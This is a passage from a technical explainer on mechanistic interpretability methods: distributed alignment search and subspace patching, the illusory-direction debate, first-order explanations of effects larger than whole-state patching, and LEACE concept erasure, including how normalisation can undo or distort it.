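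Wu and colleagues use the toy network from the original paper, which copies its input $x$ into hidden units 1 and 3, leaves unit 2 at zero, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Unit 3 carries the signal, and the equal mixture of units 1 and 2 is the illusory direction. Patching either one changes the output to the source's value. When they remove the null-space part of unit 3's direction, the patch keeps only 20% of its effect.

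However, that figure depends on using the remaining vector at its reduced length. Patching a subspace requires a unit vector, and with one, unit 3 keeps its full effect. Rescaling to unit length therefore removes the loss in this network, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss larger.

| Direction | Effect without its null-space part, at reduced length | The same, at unit length |
|---|---|---|
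| Unit 3 (faithful) | 20% | 100% |
| Units 1 and 2 (illusory) | 40% | 100% |

The table still supports their wider point, because the test can't identify the illusory direction with either calculation. The network has a single output, so its read subspace is a line, and projecting any direction onto that line and scaling the result to unit length gives the same vector. The test is more informative for an MLP with 768 outputs.

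They also object to the experiments. They regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, and they add that the logit measure can look impressive when nothing important happens. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference. But GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, so removing 46.7% of it is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues also note that several components usually contribute to one signal, and three with effects this large could together change the answer.

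The criticism of the fact experiments is stronger. The researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training may only have found a direction that produces the source's answer. This problem doesn't apply to the name task, where they tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got similar results, with interchange accuracies of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They also found that the signal is spread over many heads. A direction across all the heads of layer 8 reached about 48%, but each head alone scored 0%, and the two most important heads together scored below 20%. A head with low accuracy may still have an effect, since a small contribution rarely changes the final answer by itself.

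The two groups agree on most of the measurements but interpret them differently. Makelov and colleagues think an effect that depends on a normally inactive pathway is misleading evidence about how the model works. Wu and colleagues would regard such an effect, if well supported, as a discovery about the network's causal structure.

### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

In the name experiment, patching the learned residual direction also had a larger effect than replacing the whole residual vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain such results with a first-order calculation. They measure the output by the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. If $w$ is the gradient of this quantity at the patched vector, then for small changes

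$$\text{effect of patching } d \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta), \qquad \text{effect of patching everything} \approx w \cdot \Delta$$

For any complete set of orthogonal directions, the individual effects add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other directions together push the output back towards the base's answer.

For example, let $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole vector has an effect of 1. Patching only the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$ has an effect of 1.207, and patching only the direction orthogonal to it has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole vector because patching it also moves the vector along the second coordinate, which doesn't differ between the inputs. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, patching the whole vector has no effect, but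 patching the halfway direction, which is again a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction, has an effect of 0.5.

If the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$ is $\theta$, the largest possible effect of one direction, relative to the whole, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

For tasks with two possible answers, the median angle just before the output was 79.7 degrees. At that angle, patching a single direction can have up to about 3.3 times the effect of patching the whole residual stream. The angle predicted the largest effect in these tasks to within a few percent, before any training.

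DAS normally trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the probability of the expected answer rises. It therefore favours directions with large effects, even effects larger than the source input produces. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last token's vector after the final layer, where patching the whole vector has exactly the same effect as changing the entire input.

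DAS exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When the researchers instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input, the median difference was 3%. Testing on new pairs doesn't remove the excess if all the pairs share the direction that causes it.

### Effects that pass through attention

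The researchers mapped the internals of six models with up to a billion parameters. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places that the change in the input could reach. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching showed no significant positive effect, even when one other part of the sentence was patched too. Most of these effects were small. The median was 4% of the effect of changing the whole input.

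Tanyel and Ayvaz tested how much of this passed through attention weights by freezing the attention patterns of all later heads at their values from the base run. Freezing them removed 58% of DAS's total excess over whole-state patching, but only 10% of the total effect of whole-state patching. At the 4,300 places, it removed 75% of DAS's total effect.

A learned direction can change attention to a token even when the head reads none of the difference between the inputs. For a fixed query, let $a$ be the gradient of the head's score at the key token's vector. To first order, whole-state patching changes the score by $a \cdot \Delta$, and patching one direction changes it by $(a \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. The second quantity can be as large as

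$$\frac{1}{2}\big(a \cdot \Delta + |a|\,|\Delta|\big)$$

which is positive even if $a \cdot \Delta = 0$. In the two-token example, $a = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $\Delta = (0, 0, 0, -1)$. Their dot product is zero, but one direction can raise or lower the score by up to 0.5. A change in attention after a DAS patch is therefore weak evidence that the head reads the variable. This mechanism explains how such effects can arise, but Tanyel and Ayvaz found that it predicts where they arise no better than simpler measures do.

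The table shows the effects at several places in Qwen2.5-0.5B, as multiples of the effect of changing the whole input. The last row uses a sentence about a doctor, and all the others use a film review whose adjective and verb change between positive and negative.

| Place | Whole-state patching | DAS | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
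| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Last vector before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| "very", layer 12 (doctor sentence) | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

At "cherished", nearly all of the excess passes through attention. At the last vector it can't, because no attention layer follows.

### Comparing a learned effect with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for any learned direction:

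1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, both alone and together with one other region of the same layer, and use the larger effect as the reference.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of the reference. If it is significantly above one, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If the reference is not significantly above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the network uses the place.

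In every case, they also recommend freezing attention to see how much of the learned effect passes through it.

On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating variables, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this lead to DAS's training objective. When DAS was instead trained to match the effect of whole-state patching at each place, its score came close to that of whole-state patching. So did the score of the difference between the average vectors of two classes, which needs no training. Huang and Hahn's subspaces also came from an objective that doesn't reward changing the answer, so their results are less likely to be inflated in this way.

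The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can't show whether a direction is the right one. In the toy network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it passes. The learned residual direction in GPT-2 has a larger effect than the whole state, so it fails, although several other tests support it.

A small reference effect also doesn't show that a head ignores the variable. Suppose a score is $a + b$, and changing the input raises $a$ by 1 and lowers $b$ by 1. Whole-state patching then has no effect, although the head reads both parts. The null-space condition on a head's weights is more direct evidence of what that head reads.

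### Erasing a concept from a vector

An experimenter can also try to remove all information about a variable instead of replacing its value. *LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which guarantees that no linear classifier can then predict the variable better than a constant guess, for any convex loss.

For a concept that divides the data into classes, linear classifiers can do no better than a constant prediction exactly when all classes have the same average vector. A linear classifier's average output for a class is its output at the class average, so with a convex loss it can't do better than if every vector were replaced by its class average. If those averages are equal, its output after that replacement is the same for every class. The averages are equal exactly when no coordinate covaries with the class labels.

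Many linear maps satisfy this condition, and LEACE chooses the one that changes the vectors least on average. If two classes have averages that differ by $\delta$, and the data have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the map is

$$x \;\to\; x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

LEACE subtracts a multiple of $\delta$, and the whitened direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ determines how much. Suppose the data have mean zero and two coordinates, each with variance 1, whose correlation is 0.5, and the classes differ only in the average of the first coordinate. LEACE turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(0.5\,x_2,\ x_2)$, which keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second predicts. The mean squared change is 0.75, compared with 1 for deleting the first coordinate.

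The paper uses LEACE to measure how much language models rely on part-of-speech information. It erases it from the input to every layer, starting with the first and fitting each eraser on the vectors that the earlier erasures produce. The table gives the loss in bits per byte.

| Intervention | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia-160M | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
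| Erase a random subspace | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.57 |
| SAL (an older method) | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.17 |
| Predict from token frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

After erasure, three of the four Pythia models do worse than predicting from token frequency alone, so they have lost much more than grammar. This casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. The random subspace is also a weak control, like the random planes in Wang's experiment.

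The choice of erasure method can also change the conclusion. In BERT, an older method had to remove 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

A nonlinear classifier can detect the concept even when the classes have equal averages. Let every vector in class 0 be $(1, 0)$, and let class 1 consist of $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ in equal numbers. Both classes average $(1, 0)$, so LEACE leaves the data unchanged. But a classifier that squares the second coordinate separates the classes perfectly.

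Softmax can also give the two classes different average attention weights when their average scores are equal. Suppose a query gives each key a score of ten times the key's second coordinate, and a competing token has a score of 5. A key from class 0 scores 0 and gets 0.7% of the attention. A key from class 1 scores 10 or −10 and gets almost all or almost none of the attention, for an average of about 50%.

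*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tries to hide a concept from nonlinear classifiers too, by projecting the vectors onto fewer dimensions. Keeping fewer dimensions makes the concept harder to recover but leaves less space for other information. The LEACE paper conjectures that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear reader without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arise.

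Linear erasure can also remove too much, because it erases any covariance with the concept, however small. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an extreme example in which the concept is a vector. Every direction in the data has some covariance with the concept, so exact LEACE maps every data vector to zero.

### How normalisation can undo an erasure

Normalisation can make a concept linearly readable again after a successful erasure. In the example with two classes, scaling every vector to length 1 leaves class 0 at $(1, 0)$ and moves class 1 to $(0.71, \pm 0.71)$. The first coordinate was 1 for every vector before, but is now 0.71 in class 1, so a linear reader can separate the classes perfectly with a threshold between 0.71 and 1. This happens because the vectors in the two classes had different lengths, and dividing each vector by its length turned that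 difference into a difference in the first coordinate.

An eraser therefore has to act after the normalisation step for its guarantee to hold for the next layer's input. The experiments in *LEACE* erase immediately after LayerNorm or RMSNorm. In a model with QK-Norm, however, the head normalises its keys again. If $W_K$ keeps both coordinates in the example, this second normalisation makes the classes linearly separable in the keys. A researcher can detect the problem by training a new linear classifier on the vectors or keys after the last normalisation.

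Freezing the scale factor helps only if the frozen value doesn't depend on the class. If every token keeps the factor from its own original vector, class 0 still has a factor of 1 and class 1 a factor of 0.71, so the class averages differ again. Using one fixed factor for all tokens would keep the averages equal.

### How deletion rescales everything else

Deleting part of a vector before normalisation also has a side effect on the parts that remain. If the deleted part is orthogonal to the rest and has a share $s$ of the squared length, normalisation makes everything else larger by a factor of

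$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - s}}$$

than it would have been without the deletion. Removing a part with 36% of the squared length leaves 64%, so the vector is 0.8 times as long, and every other part becomes 1.25 times as large after normalisation. For a part with 80% of the squared length, the factor is 2.24.

This stretching can change attention in a head that doesn't read the deleted part. If two keys score 10 and 9, the first gets 73% of the attention. If an experimenter then deletes an unread part with 36% of the squared length from the second key's token, that key's score rises to 11.25 and it gets 78% of the attention. Deleting the same share from both key tokens and the query token multiplies all scores by $1.25^2 \approx 1.56$, which sharpens the attention without changing the order of the keys. Wang deleted a plane from every layer's input to disrupt induction, and the same stretching may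 account for some of the damage.

The most direct control is to repeat the deletion with each token's scale factor frozen at its original value. Any change that remains at this head must then come from the deleted content. The second key keeps its score of 9, so the head was responding only to the rescaling. The frozen factors can still reveal a class after erasure, but that doesn't matter here because this control only tests whether the head reads the deleted part.

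Another control restores the vector's length by filling the deleted subspace with other content of the same length, such as the corresponding part of another token's vector. Stretching the shortened vector doesn't work, because normalisation cancels the stretch and the remaining parts are still 1.25 times too large. If the subspace is a single line, the only alternative of equal length is the same component with the opposite sign. The replacement may have a meaning of its own, so it is safer to average the results over several replacements where possible.

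Deleting a random subspace with the same number of dimensions doesn't control for the rescaling. A random 18-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional stream contains about 2.3% of a typical vector's squared length, so deleting it enlarges the rest by only 1.2%. A fair comparison would delete a subspace that the head is known not to read and that contains the same share of the squared length as the one being tested.

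Replacing a part with its value from real text can also change the length, but that change may reflect the model's normal behaviour. In the two-token example with Pre-Norm, shortening the identity part of $A$ from 2 to 1 raises $A$'s score from 0.447 to 0.707. A natural token with the same position and the shorter identity would get the same score. Freezing the scale factor separates what the head reads through $W_K$ from the effect of normalisation.
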